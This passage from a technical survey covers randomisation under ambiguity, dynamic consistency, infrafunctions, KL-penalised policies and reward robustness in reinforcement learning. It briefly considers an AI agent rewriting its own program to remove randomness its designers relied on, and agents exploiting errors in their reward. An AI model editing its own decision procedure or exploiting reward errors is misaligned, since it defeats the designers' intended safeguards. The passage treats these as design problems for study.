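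for any two events. Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, found that the value of a coin depends on where the theory puts it. People with such beliefs may strictly prefer to randomise in Anscombe and Aumann's framework, where the coin is part of the outcome. In a framework like Savage's, where the coin is part of the state, they never do.

A short calculation shows why. Let the capacity v be 0.4 for red and for black, and 0.5 for heads and for tails. A bet that wins only on red with heads should be worth half of 0.4, or 0.2. A bet that loses only on red with tails wins on heads and on black with tails, so it should be worth 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Let E be the event that Raiffa's bettor wins (red with heads or black with tails), and let F be heads. Then "E or F" is everything except red with tails, and "E and F" is red with heads, so convexity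 gives v(E) ≤ 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.4. The toss is therefore worth no more than a plain bet on red.

Peter Klibanoff objected in 2001 that preferences of this kind do not treat the coin as independent of the urn. The example supports him. A convex capacity acts like maxmin over a set of distributions. One distribution in this set assigns probability 0.2 to each of red with heads and black with tails, and 0.3 to each of the other two combinations. Under that distribution, the chance of red is 40% after heads and 60% after tails, as if the adversary had seen the coin. If a maxmin bettor considers only distributions that make the coin independent, the toss is worth 0.5. The dispute between frameworks is therefore over whether the urn can depend on the coin, and Klibanoff seems right for an ordinary coin and an urn that is already filled.

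Saito's theory allows for people anywhere between the two answers. He drops reversal of order and requires only that two lotteries over acts be equally good when they match both state by state and bet by bet. Together with the maxmin axioms, this leads to

V = δ · min over p of Σ α_i E_p(f_i) + (1 − δ) · Σ α_i min over p of E_p(f_i).

In the urn with 40 to 60 red balls, the toss is worth 0.4 + 0.1δ. At δ = 1 the bettor agrees with Raiffa, at δ = 0 she sees no point in tossing, and if δ is negative she would rather not toss. If her set contains more than one distribution, her choices identify δ uniquely. Game theorists had already used both δ = 0 and δ = 1 for ambiguity-averse players, whose mixed strategies are ex-ante randomisations. Saito reports that both values can give implausible predictions and that values in between can do better.

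The weight δ measures an attitude, but Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, derive the coin's partial value from a belief about the order of moves. The decision-maker thinks that nature has already picked a scenario, which is a set M of distributions, and will pick a distribution from M after she moves. Her value for a lottery over acts is

min over M of Σ α_i [min over p in M of E_p(f_i)].

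Suppose nature fixes a range of ten balls somewhere between 40 and 60 red, such as 43 to 53, before the coin is tossed, and chooses the exact number after it lands. A bet on either colour alone is still worth 0.4, since the range could be the worst one for that colour. If the range is 43 to 53, the worst case is 43 winning balls after heads and 47 after tails, for an average of 45. The average is the same for every such range, so the toss is worth 0.45. Saito's formula gives the same value at δ = ½. The coin protects her only against the part of the ambiguity that nature settled before the toss.

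Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, describe a person who dislikes tossing. Her two bets concern different things, one the temperature in Athens and the other the temperature in Beijing, and she knows neither city well. With a bet on Athens, only Athens matters to her. A coin toss between the bets makes both cities matter and still leaves her with an ambiguous bet. In their model, she chooses how finely to perceive the ambiguity, at a cost c(M), and values a lottery over acts at

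max over M of [Σ α_i min over p in M of E_p(f_i) − c(M)].

Smaller, more precise sets take more effort to reach. Suppose each bet has a chance of winning between 40% and 60%, and she can narrow this to 50% for one city, but not both, by thinking hard about it. Each bet is then worth 0.5, but the toss is worth only 0.45, because the coin may pick the city she hasn't thought about. This loss would disappear if she could think after the toss, so the order of moves matters here too, although this time the moves are her own.

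This motive is absent from Ellsberg's urn because both bets there depend on the same balls. But the model also allows for people who choose between acts exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would, and differ only in their attitude to a coin toss. In one of Akita and Nakamura's examples, the decision-maker ranks all acts as if two states were equally likely and values a bet on either state at ½, yet she values a coin toss between those bets at ¼.

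### Experiments with unknown urns

Few ambiguity-averse people value the coin unprompted, though many come to value it once somebody explains the argument and offers to toss it for them. *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization* (Dominiak and Schnedler, 2009) tested directly whether ambiguity aversion goes with liking to randomise, and found no positive association. By Saito's count, 17 of the 35 ambiguity-averse subjects were indifferent to tossing the coin beforehand, while some of the other 18 liked it and the rest disliked it. Of the 14 ambiguity-neutral subjects, 12 were also indifferent. Saito's δ can describe all these people, but it does so by varying from person to person.

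Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people accept Raiffa's argument when they hear it. Students in Santa Barbara could bet on drawing a white ball from a box of 49 white and 51 red balls, or choose green or yellow and bet on drawing that colour from a box of 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. A winning bet paid $10. Some students could also have a fair coin decide between green and yellow, with another participant tossing it after drawing the balls. Each student made only one paid choice, so nobody could hedge by combining choices.

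Before choosing, some groups watched short videos that did not recommend any bet. One presented the state-by-state view, showing that tossing the coin wins half the time whichever colour the ball is. The other presented the bet-by-bet view, showing that the chance of winning is unknown whichever side the coin lands on. Groups without the coin option heard the same arguments about an imaginary coin.

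| Videos | Chose white, no coin option | Chose white, coin option | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 of 58 (45%) | 20 of 54 (37%) | 14 of 54 (26%) |
| For the coin | 12 of 44 (27%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Against the coin | not run | 18 of 44 (41%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |
| Both | 35 of 60 (58%) | 13 of 56 (23%) | 31 of 56 (55%) |

Without videos, offering the coin did not significantly change how many students chose white. After both videos, 58% of students without the coin option chose white, compared with 23% of those with it. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that up to 35% of their subjects are ambiguity averse in the way the theories describe and would want a device that randomises for them. The students without the option had heard how to toss a coin in their heads, but this evidently did not satisfy them. The researchers added the comparison after seeing the data,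 so it deserves some caution.

Not all of the 31 students who chose the coin after both videos belong to this group, because someone who thinks green and yellow are equally likely can choose the coin out of indifference. The 13 who still chose white are a problem for every theory in the previous section. The toss came after the draw, so even someone who sees no use in ex-ante randomising should have preferred the coin.

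An experiment can also introduce a coin toss unintentionally. Researchers often ask several questions and pay for one at random, so a subject who bets on red in one question and on black in another has in effect made Raiffa's bet. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, looked for this effect in 434 subjects. Each subject could bet on a bag with one red and one blue chip to win €10, or on a bag with two chips of unknown colours to win €10.20. Anyone who chose the known bag accepted a smaller prize to avoid ambiguity.

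In a control group, subjects picked one colour and then one bag, and 50% picked the known bag. In the other groups, they chose a bag for each colour, and a die decided which choice counted. Only 25% to 29% picked the known bag for both colours. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated the die as a hedge. The share picking the known bag for both colours was 28.7% when the experimenters settled the die before the subjects chose and 25.3% when they rolled it after drawing the chips, which is not a significant difference. Subjects who hedged seem to have satisfied reversal of order.

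The true drop may be smaller, because requiring two choices of the known bag is a stricter test than requiring one. In the two groups who made only two choices each, the known bag accounted for about 43% of all choices, not far below the control's 50%. Many subjects chose it for only one colour. If these subjects had definite views about the colours, the comparison with the control is fair, but if some of them were careless, hedging explains less of the difference. Not everyone in the two groups was choosing at random, since 41% took the unknown bag both times, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

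A follow-up with 215 subjects varied when the experimenter filled the unknown bag. According to the models of Saito and of Ke and Zhang, subjects could hedge by randomising in their heads if the bag was already full, but not if the experimenter filled it after they had chosen. Baillon and colleagues found no sign of this. In some groups they also filled the bag after settling the random payment, which should have made the payment useless as a hedge. Ambiguity aversion was nevertheless 11 percentage points lower in those groups than in the single-choice groups. The evidence is weak (p = 0.093), since the pandemic ended the study early and no pairwise difference was significant, but it suggests that people think less carefully about the order of moves than the models assume.

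Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, uses the demand for hedging to measure how much ambiguity a person perceives. For a number q between 0 and 1, she chooses among three lotteries for the same prize:

- one that pays with probability q if an event occurs;
- one that pays with probability 1 − q if it does not;
- a mixture that pays with probability q(1 − q) in either case.

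A maxmin bettor who thinks the event has a probability between a and b values the first bet at aq, the second at (1 − b)(1 − q) and the mixture at q(1 − q). The mixture is best exactly when 1 − q lies between a and b. With a range from 0.4 to 0.6 and q = 0.5, for example, the three values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.25. Someone with a single probability for the event would never strictly prefer the mixture and would be indifferent at only one value of q, so a person who picks it at two or more values has revealed a range of probabilities.

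In a pilot with 43 participants in Frankfurt, about 45% took the hedge when the bet was on drawing a dotted ball from an urn with an unknown number of dotted balls. Only 15% took it when the bet was on a blue ball and they knew that 30 of the 90 balls were blue. The shares were almost as high for a rise in the stock market and for another participant's move in a game as for the dotted ball. This shows that people will take a hedge when someone has worked it out for them. However, the hedge came with a single known probability, so the participants may have been choosing known odds over unknown ones, as in Ellsberg's original example, without seeing any merit in tossing a coin.

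### Randomising when the odds are known

People also randomise when there is no ambiguity. In an experiment that Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva published in 2017, subjects chose between lotteries with known odds and knew they would face the same question several times in a row. A large majority still varied their answers. When chance decides which answer counts for payment, switching between answers works like tossing a coin, and nobody gains by this under expected utility.

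Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger, Ortoleva and Gil Riella offered an explanation in *Deliberately Stochastic* (2019). Their decision-maker treats every mixture of the lotteries on the menu as an option and picks the best mixture, whose probabilities are her choice frequencies. One version of the theory uses the cautious rule, which values a lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent over a set of utility functions. We can see how this leads to randomising by using the two functions that reproduced the Allais pattern earlier, −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8.

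| Lottery | Certainty equivalent under −exp(−0.0002x) | Certainty equivalent under x^0.8 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% chance of $10,000 | $548 | $706 | $548 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $598 | $530 | $530 |
| Coin toss between them | $573 | $617 | $573 |

The first function gives the long shot a low value and the second gives the smaller prize a low value, so neither function makes both parts of a mixture look bad. The best mixture picks the long shot about 30% of the time and is worth $583. The adversary chooses a utility function without seeing the draw, so tossing a coin helps for the same reason as it did against the KL adversary.

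This theory can explain mixing only when there are at least three different prizes. If the only outcomes are winning or losing a fixed sum, every increasing utility function ranks a higher chance of winning above a lower one, and no mixture can beat the best option on the menu. The theory therefore cannot explain why 15% of Schmidt's participants mixed their bets on the blue ball, whose odds they knew. Error is a more likely cause, and it probably also accounts for some of the 45% who mixed their bets on the dotted ball.

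## Keeping to a randomised plan over time

Someone who tosses a coin to choose between lotteries can ignore the result, and a machine might rewrite its own program to stop randomising. A reason to randomise is of little use unless it still holds when the agent acts.

### The self-modification objection

Diffractor's post on infrafunctions starts with an AI agent that has a utility function and sometimes selects inferior options at random. By Proposition 1 of the post, the agent would gain expected utility by never selecting them, so if it can edit itself, it has an incentive to remove the randomness. If this is right, a designer cannot rely on an agent to keep imitating a distribution of human behaviour, or to keep sampling from a range of good plans, once the agent is capable enough to change how it chooses.

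The objection assumes that the agent judges the edit by expected utility, but an agent whose objective is a concave function F will judge it by F. Any program it could switch to produces some distribution over options, so no switch can improve on a program that already maximises F. In the running example at β = 1, the softmax scores 1.309. Rewriting itself to choose A for certain would lower the agent's score to 0.901, so it leaves its program alone. If F is strictly concave and its best distribution is a mixture, removing the randomness always lowers the score. If F is linear between two options that tie for best, the agent can stop randomising between them without lowering its score.

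### Why not toss again?

The agent makes that comparison before the draw. Suppose it draws B from the softmax, then evaluates F again as if it had not drawn. Choosing B for certain scores −0.099 and a new draw scores 1.309, so it draws again. It would do the same after A or C, so it would never act. If it instead kept A whenever A came up and redrew otherwise, it would always end up choosing A.

Machina (1989) gives the best-known version of this problem in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either. Benjamin loses the toss. He reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, telling him that he has had his chance.

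Benjamin's argument relies on what decision theorists call consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Machina rejects this principle for people who violate the independence axiom. In his view, the risk that Benjamin has already borne in the first toss is still relevant. The mother can check this by comparing whole plans. If she scores a plan by the smaller of the two children's chances, a single toss scores ½. Tossing a second time whenever Benjamin loses gives him a chance of ¾ and Abigail ¼, so that plan scores only ¼.

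In *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, Peter Wakker is sceptical of such cases. He thinks people keep to their earlier plans because of confounding factors, such as an outside commitment or a stage missing from the decision tree. For instance, the mother may have promised to respect the coin, or she may value a treat won fairly more than one given as a favour. Expected utility can accommodate both motives if the outcomes are described in more detail. This explanation does not help an agent that randomises because its utility estimates may be wrong, since such an agent values an option the same however it was selected.

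### A conflict between two branches

The same conflict can arise when the randomness comes from the environment instead of the agent's own coin. Suppose that the environment leads to one of two branches with equal probability, and that the robust set contains two utility functions, V₁ and V₂. Each pair below gives a result's utility under V₁, then under V₂. In the first branch, the agent chooses between a = (0, 3) and b = (2, 2). The second branch yields (4, 0).

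| | Utility under V₁ | Utility under V₂ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to choose a | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Plan to choose b | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| a, judged afresh on arrival | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| b, judged afresh on arrival | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In advance, the agent prefers a to b by 1.5 to 1, because the other branch already yields value under V₁ but none under V₂. If the agent forgets the other branch on arrival, it prefers b by 2 to 0. Mixing a and b does not help at either stage.

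An agent that judges afresh therefore has an incentive to modify itself. At the start, it would give up almost 0.5 under both utility functions to guarantee that it later chose *a*. But the edit it wants would remove the fresh judgement and leave any randomising in place. It would also give up some utility to avoid learning which branch it was in, if not knowing made it keep to *a*. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) say that one reason to want dynamic consistency is that free information can be harmful without it.

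### The infrafunction update

Diffractor's post removes the conflict by changing the utility functions as events unfold. Let h be a history, meaning the actions and observations so far, and let P(h) be the probability of reaching it. For each V in the robust set, let R(V) be the part of its expected utility that comes from courses of events that do not pass through h. The update replaces V with

V_h(x) = P(h) V(x) + R(V),

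where x is any complete course of events that passes through h. The agent then maximises the worst case over the updated functions.

In the example, P(h) is ½, R(V₁) is ½ · 4 = 2, and R(V₂) is 0. The updated utilities of a are ½ · 0 + 2 = 2 and ½ · 3 = 1.5, while those of b are 3 and 1. These are the first two rows of the table, so a again has the higher worst-case utility, 1.5 compared with 1.

According to the post's Dynamic Consistency theorem, this always works. The theorem holds fixed the environment, the history h and the agent's behaviour everywhere except after h. If the agent maximises the updated infrafunction after h, its whole policy scores at least as high under the original infrafunction as it would if the agent maximised any other infrafunction after h. This is because, for each V, the expected value of V_h after h equals the expected value of V under the whole policy. A continuation's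 worst case under the updated infrafunction therefore equals the whole policy's worst case under the original one, so the same continuation maximises both.

The rule also favours keeping to the first toss when Benjamin loses. Let one utility function count only Abigail's treat and the other only Benjamin's. When the coin favours Abigail, Benjamin's function still includes a constant ½ for the outcome in which he would have won. Giving Abigail the treat yields ½ under both functions. Tossing again yields ¼ under Abigail's function and ¾ under Benjamin's, so the worst case falls to ¼. The softmax agent has a similar reason to keep B after drawing it. If its policy were to replace B with A, the probabilities of A, B and C would become 0.910, 0 and 0.090, and its score would fall from 1.309 to 1.024.

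An agent can keep to a randomised plan without randomising in every branch. In the two-branch example, V₂ is the worst updated function for both a and b, so the agent acts in this branch exactly like an ordinary maximiser of V₂. Diffractor describes functions that score well in other branches as dropping out, meaning that the agent will accept a loss under them in this branch as long as it isn't disastrous.

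### Knowing what one would have done elsewhere

The constants R(V) depend on events that did not happen and on how the agent would have responded to them. If the other branch yielded (1, 0) instead of (4, 0), or any other first number below 2, b would be the better choice here. An agent that wrongly believes the other branch yields (0, 4) will choose b and reduce the guarantee of its actual policy from 1.5 to 1.

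An agent that correctly knows its own behaviour can still follow a poor plan, because the theorem treats that behaviour as fixed. Suppose that both branches offer a safe option worth (1, 1), while the left branch also offers (4, 0) and the right branch (0, 4). If the agent expects to play safe on the right, it should play safe on the left, since taking (4, 0) there would lower the worst case from 1 to 0.5. The same holds with the sides reversed. Playing safe in both branches is therefore stable under the update, although taking both risky options would raise the worst case to 2. The agent has to find the better plan before it starts, and the update then keeps it to that plan.

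### Rectangular sets of priors

Economists found the same conflict with ambiguous probabilities. Hanany and Klibanoff use an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow. Suppose a maxmin bettor thinks that between 30 and 50 of the balls are red. One ball is drawn. A bet on red pays 1 if the ball is red or yellow, and a bet on black pays 1 if it is black or yellow. Before she chooses a bet, she learns whether the ball is yellow. The table gives the values of the two bets. The middle column gives their values after she learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every distribution in her set by Bayes' rule.

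| Bet | In advance | After "not yellow" | In advance, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, and also yellow | 0.667 | 0.429 | 0.571 |
| Black, and also yellow | 0.583 | 0.444 | 0.583 |

She plans to bet on red, since the number of balls that are red or yellow is known, but once yellow is ruled out she switches to black. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, prevent such switches by restricting the set of distributions. A set is rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with conditional probabilities from other members after each piece of news always gives a distribution in the set. One can then find the worst case of a plan one stage at a time, starting from the end. They prove that a person who follows maxmin at every stage and meets some standard conditions on time and risk is dynamically consistent exactly when her set is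 rectangular and she updates each member by Bayes' rule.

The last column shows the result of using the smallest rectangular set that contains the bettor's original one. This set lets the probability of black range from 0.259 to 0.429, although she knows that a third of the balls are black. She now prefers black from the start. Her choices are consistent, but she no longer shows Ellsberg's preference for known odds. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this reversal in a similar urn example, but reply that the set in the formula also reflects the person's backward reasoning, so it need not match the probabilities she considers possible. They find rectangular sets more natural when beliefs concern one step at a time, as with a random walk whose chance of rising at each step lies between two limits. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that only the contingencies a person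 envisages and plans for should count, and that this justifies restrictions such as Epstein and Schneider's on principle. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find a similar condition for a rival theory of ambiguity.

For utility functions, the counterpart of a rectangular set lets the adversary choose V₁ in one branch and V₂ in the other. The other branch, (4, 0), is then worth 0, so the plan with a is worth 0 and the plan with b is worth 1. The agent chooses b both in advance and on arrival, but gives up the 1.5 that the plan with a guarantees against the original set. If the branches are the two results of the agent's own coin toss, the adversary moves after the toss, so randomising no longer helps. A designer who wants the agent to keep randomising therefore can't use this remedy for the agent's own draws.

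### Plan-dependent updating

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set of distributions and change how the bettor updates it. They require only that the act she chose in advance remain optimal among the feasible acts that have the same payoffs in the events the news rules out. To meet this requirement, she applies Bayes' rule to some distributions in her set and discards the rest. After "not yellow", her full set gives black a probability between 4/9 and 4/7. If she planned to bet on red, she keeps the distributions that give black a probability between 4/9 and ½, so red is worth ½ and black 4/9. If neither bet pays on yellow, she plans to bet on black and keeps those between ½ and 4/7.

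With only two bets, setting the probability of black to exactly ½ would work in both cases. Suppose we add a third bet that pays 19/36 on either red or black and the same as the others on yellow. The best plans do not change, but to keep to them she now needs a probability of black of at most 17/36 in the first case and at least 19/36 in the second. No single update satisfies both, so her update has to depend on the plan. Hanany and Klibanoff prove more generally that no consistent rule of this kind can ignore the feasible set, even if it takes the planned act into account. On rectangular sets, their rules that discard the fewest distributions agree with ordinary Bayesian updating of every member.

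Diffractor's update does not depend on the feasible set. It ranks continuations by ranking the complete policies they belong to, which is also how Machina proposed to define later preferences over lotteries. The resulting objective is a worst case over functions with different constants attached. Hanany and Klibanoff require the updated preferences to be maxmin over ordinary probabilities, without these constants. They show that no such rule can preserve the whole ranking of feasible acts, so theirs ensures only that the best act stays best. The equivalent step in the two-branch example would be to discard V₁ on arrival, after which a beats b by 3 to 2.

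*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extended the approach to ambiguity-averse preferences in general, and *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gave algorithms for the maxmin case. All these rules require a person to remember her plan, the alternatives to it, or both.

### The chain rule for KL divergence

The KL penalty makes most of this memory unnecessary. Suppose an agent acts several times. Write μ(a|h) for the probability that its policy gives to action a after history h, and ν(a|h) for the probability under the reference policy. The probability of a complete course of events x is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the observations. The environment's factors are the same under μ and ν, so they cancel in the ratio, and

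log(μ(x)/ν(x)) = Σ log(μ(a_t|h_t)/ν(a_t|h_t)),

with the sum running over the steps t. Averaging both sides under μ gives the chain rule:

KL(μ‖ν) = Σ E_μ[KL(μ(·|h_t)‖ν(·|h_t))].

The penalty on the whole policy is therefore the sum of the expected penalties at each step. For any history h, the agent's total score can be written as

F = P(h) F_h + terms that its behaviour after h cannot affect,

where F_h is its expected utility from h onwards minus 1/β times the expected KL penalties from h onwards. The continuation that maximises F_h is also best for the whole plan, whatever happens in other branches. If one branch offers A, B and C, the agent applies the softmax to them as if this were its only decision, however valuable the other branch is.

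The agent can therefore plan backwards. If an earlier action leads to this menu, the agent values that action at 1.309 when β = 1. If the only alternative gives a utility of 1 for certain, and the reference policy takes each action half the time, the agent picks the first action under the softmax with probability 3.702/(3.702 + 2.718) = 0.577. When an action can lead to several menus, the agent first averages their values using the environment's probabilities, which the agent cannot change.

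This also fits the worst-case reading, in which the adversary's best reply lowers the utility of x by 1/β times the sum of the logarithms above. Because this reduction depends only on the policy's probabilities along x, Diffractor's update gives the same KL-penalised objective for the rest of the history, up to a positive factor and an additive constant. The agent must still remember that it has already drawn an action, because the penalty applies to the distribution of the actions it takes. If it redraws until it gets A, its policy at that step is to take A with certainty, and the penalty is log 3.

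Not all penalties split up like this. For example, an agent that guards against an average error of ε = ½ over whole courses of events has a penalty of ½ times the largest ratio μ(x)/ν(x). If it faces only A, B and C, it mixes A and B equally, as before. But if there is a probability of ½ that it will instead face a menu with options worth 20, 10 and 0, the larger stakes justify a ratio of 3 in that branch. Since only the largest ratio counts, the agent can also use a ratio of 3 in the original branch without increasing the penalty. It then chooses A for certain there, so a quantiliser of this kind needs to know what it would do in the other branch before it can choose in this one.

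A fixed limit on KL divergence also makes the best choice in one branch depend on the others, because all the branches share that limit. Epstein and Schneider show this for the limit that Hansen and Sargent place on the adversary who distorts probabilities. They compare two consumers with the same preferences, remaining wealth and future prices. The consumers plan different consumption from then on, although the only relevant difference between them is in the prices each would have faced after an event that didn't occur. If a penalty θ replaces the limit, the chain rule applies to the adversary's distribution over events, and the value of a plan before any news arrives is the soft minimum of the values of its continuations. The soft minimum rises whenever one of those values rises, so the best choice after one piece of news doesn't depend on what would have followed another.

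## Reward errors in reinforcement learning and language-model training

In reinforcement learning, an agent in each state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to another state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward is usually somebody's estimate of what they want, so an agent that maximises it may exploit the errors in the estimate.

### From one choice to many steps

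We can treat a policy as a single choice by recording how often it leads to each state and action. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor γ below 1 at each step. A visit to state s with action a after t steps has weight (1 − γ)γ^t, and μ(s, a) is the expected total weight of such visits. The weights add up to 1, so μ is a distribution over pairs of states and actions. The policy's expected discounted reward is Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ), which is linear in μ.

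The agent can act in a state only as often as it reaches that state, so it cannot produce every distribution over state-action pairs. The distributions it can produce form a convex set M. For any μ in M, dividing μ(s, a) by the total weight of state s under μ gives a policy that produces μ.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, consider any concave, upper-semicontinuous objective R(μ). It may be expected reward minus a KL penalty on the actions. It may also involve no reward at all, as when an agent explores by maximising the entropy of its visits, or imitates an expert by keeping μ close to the expert's distribution. For any reward function r′, let best(r′) be the highest expected reward that a policy can earn, and let

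cost(r′) = max over μ of [R(μ) − Σ μ(s, a) r′(s, a)].

Their first theorem is

max over μ in M of R(μ) = inf over r′ of [best(r′) + cost(r′)].

For each r′, expected reward under r′ plus cost(r′) is a linear function of μ that is never below R, and the lower envelope of these functions is the concave curve R. An adversary picks the r′ that minimises this sum, and the cost(r′) term stops the adversary from making every reward very low.

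According to the second theorem, if μ* maximises R and r* attains the infimum, then μ* is also optimal for the ordinary reward r*. The proof is short:

R(μ*) ≤ Σ μ*(s, a) r*(s, a) + cost(r*) ≤ best(r*) + cost(r*) = R(μ*).

Both inequalities must therefore be equalities, so μ* earns best(r*).

Husain and colleagues find this striking, because a policy that maximises some other objective turns out to be optimal for a reward in the usual sense. But every other policy is optimal for the same reward too. They show that the worst-case reward can take the form

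r*(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state),

where V assigns a number to each state. When these rewards are added up with discounting, the V of every later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the V of the starting state remains, whatever the agent does. This is the flat utility function of the single-choice case, spread over many steps.

For example, suppose β = 1 and the agent first chooses between a sure utility of 1 and a menu of A, B and C, which it values at 1.309. If the reference policy takes each first action half the time, the starting value is 1.166. The worst-case reward subtracts 0.143 for entering the menu, gives 1.309 for each of A, B and C, and raises the sure option to 1.166. Every policy then receives a total of 1.166. As with a single choice, the penalised policy is preferable because of its guarantee against the other rewards in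 the robust set.

Brekelmans and colleagues describe a robust set for a KL penalty on the actions by applying the exponential condition to each state separately. An adversary that lowers the reward for one action must therefore raise the reward for another action in the same state.

Husain and colleagues also find an implicit penalty in Q-learning, a family of algorithms that estimate the long-run value of each action. Exact values satisfy an equation linking each state to its successors, but neural networks satisfy it only approximately, so designers train them to make the squared violations small. With finitely many states and actions, minimising the estimated value of the starting state plus a quarter of the sum of squared violations gives the same optimum as maximising reward minus Σ μ(s, a)². An algorithm can therefore be somewhat robust to reward errors even if its designer did not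 deliberately add a penalty.

### Tests that change the reward

Brekelmans and colleagues computed worst-case rewards for a small grid world in which the agent can move up, down, left or right. It receives +5 for picking up a pill, −1 for stepping into water and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. They trained policies with entropy bonuses of three strengths, each equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Under the two stronger bonuses, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water when the agent is in the cell to the left of the goal. Since the reference policy gives each move probability 1/4, the adversary cannot cut the reward for a move by more than (log 4)/β, or 1.386 at β = 1. With the weakest bonus, the policy is almost deterministic and the adversary can do little.

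They also checked that the four moves in each cell were equally good after the adversary's changes, which confirms that training had found the optimal policies. The check does not show how the policies would perform if somebody had specified the wrong reward, because the changes to the rewards were only hypothetical.

Husain and colleagues trained agents on wrong rewards in two tasks. When training an agent to swing a pendulum upright, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or less. When training a simulated cheetah to run, they added about 3 to every reward of 0 or less. They then measured performance on the true reward over 1,000 episodes. In both tasks, some entropy bonus gave better results than none, but too much (a weight of 1 for the pendulum and 2.5 for the cheetah) worsened performance.

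These results are encouraging, but they do not follow from the theorem. Where the training rewards were wrong, they were too high, so an agent that moves at random and spends time in the affected states earns less under the true reward than under the training reward. The robust set contains no such reward, because the adversary cannot lower the value of the reference policy below its estimate. The improvement may have come from better exploration instead.

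The reward test in Eysenbach and Levine's *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* has a different problem. They trained agents on four standard control tasks, with and without an entropy bonus, and scored each policy π on its own worst-case reward, r(s, a) − log π(a|s). Both kinds of agent earned a high ordinary reward, but only those with the bonus did well on the worst-case reward. The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so the worst-case score is reward plus entropy. The agents with the bonus were trained to maximise the same sum, but with a weight of 1/5 on the entropy. The test shows that their training worked, but gives little evidence of how they would handle mistakes that a designer might actually make.

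An experiment in their appendix is closer to a designer's problem. There are five options and five candidate reward functions, drawn at random, and the designer wants a policy that does well under the worst of the five. Eysenbach and Levine look for a training reward r whose robust set contains all the candidates, which means that

Σ exp(r(a) − r′(a)) ≤ 1 for every candidate r′,

with the sum running over the options. They then maximise r plus an entropy bonus. The table gives the average worst-case reward over ten such problems, as a fraction of the best possible.

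| Policy | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|
| Training reward chosen to cover the candidates, plus entropy bonus | 0.91 |
| Each option with equal probability | 0.60 |
| Best option when each is valued at its lowest candidate reward | 0.56 |

The first method falls short of 1 because its robust set covers many rewards besides the five candidates. Choosing blindly does slightly better than the third rule, which looks careful. This shows how much randomising helps when the adversary must commit to one reward function. The exact fractions mean less because they depend on the constants Eysenbach and Levine added to make all the rewards positive.

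They also prove that, for any set of candidate rewards, some training reward leads exactly to the best worst-case policy. That reward is the logarithm of the policy's probabilities, so the designer would have to find the policy before writing down the reward.

### Tests that change the surroundings

An agent may also face an environment whose transition probabilities, p̃, differ from the probabilities p it trained with. A trajectory that is twice as likely under p̃ as under p contributes twice as much to the agent's expected reward, just as if its probability had stayed the same and its reward had doubled. Taking logarithms turns the change in probability into a term added to the log reward. Robustness to changed rewards can therefore be converted into robustness to changed transition probabilities.

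Eysenbach and Levine use this to prove a lower bound on performance under p̃. The bound applies to an agent that maximises entropy plus the reward

(1/T) log r(s, a) + entropy of the next state,

where T is the number of steps and r must be positive. This is more pessimistic than r, because the logarithm gives little credit for high rewards and a lot of weight to low ones. An agent trained on r itself does not get the guarantee. Calculating the second term requires knowledge of how random the environment is in each state, although it can be dropped if every state is equally random.

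The set of changes the adversary may make has an odd shape. In one worked example, the next state is normally distributed around a mean that depends on the current state and action. The adversary cannot shift this mean by any amount without also increasing the variance.

Their experiments involve changes of a more practical kind.

| Task | Change after training | With entropy bonus | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
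| Push a puck to a goal | Three blocks across the direct route | Often gets round them | Almost always hits them |
| Push a puck to a goal | A push to the puck at step 20 | Copes with large pushes if the bonus is large | Copes only with small pushes |
| Insert a peg in a hole | The worst shift of the hole that a search could find | Still succeeds at 1.5 and 2 cm | Fails at 1.5 and 2 cm |
| Cross a plane to a goal | An L-shaped wall | Often gets round it | Always hits it |

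The agent trained with the bonus learns many routes to the goal, some of which remain open after the change, while the agent trained without it always takes the same route and fails if something blocks that route. Adding random noise to the second agent's movements can get it round the L-shaped wall, but also takes it into heavily penalised areas. The first agent varies its randomness from state to state, moving predictably near those areas and more freely once it has passed them.

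Eysenbach and Levine also changed the masses of simulated objects and compared the entropy bonus with two methods that train against an explicit adversary. A large bonus did at least as well as these more complex methods. But the size of the bonus matters and has to be set for each task. They used a weight of 0.01 for pushing the puck past the blocks and 10 for pressing a button with a robot arm.

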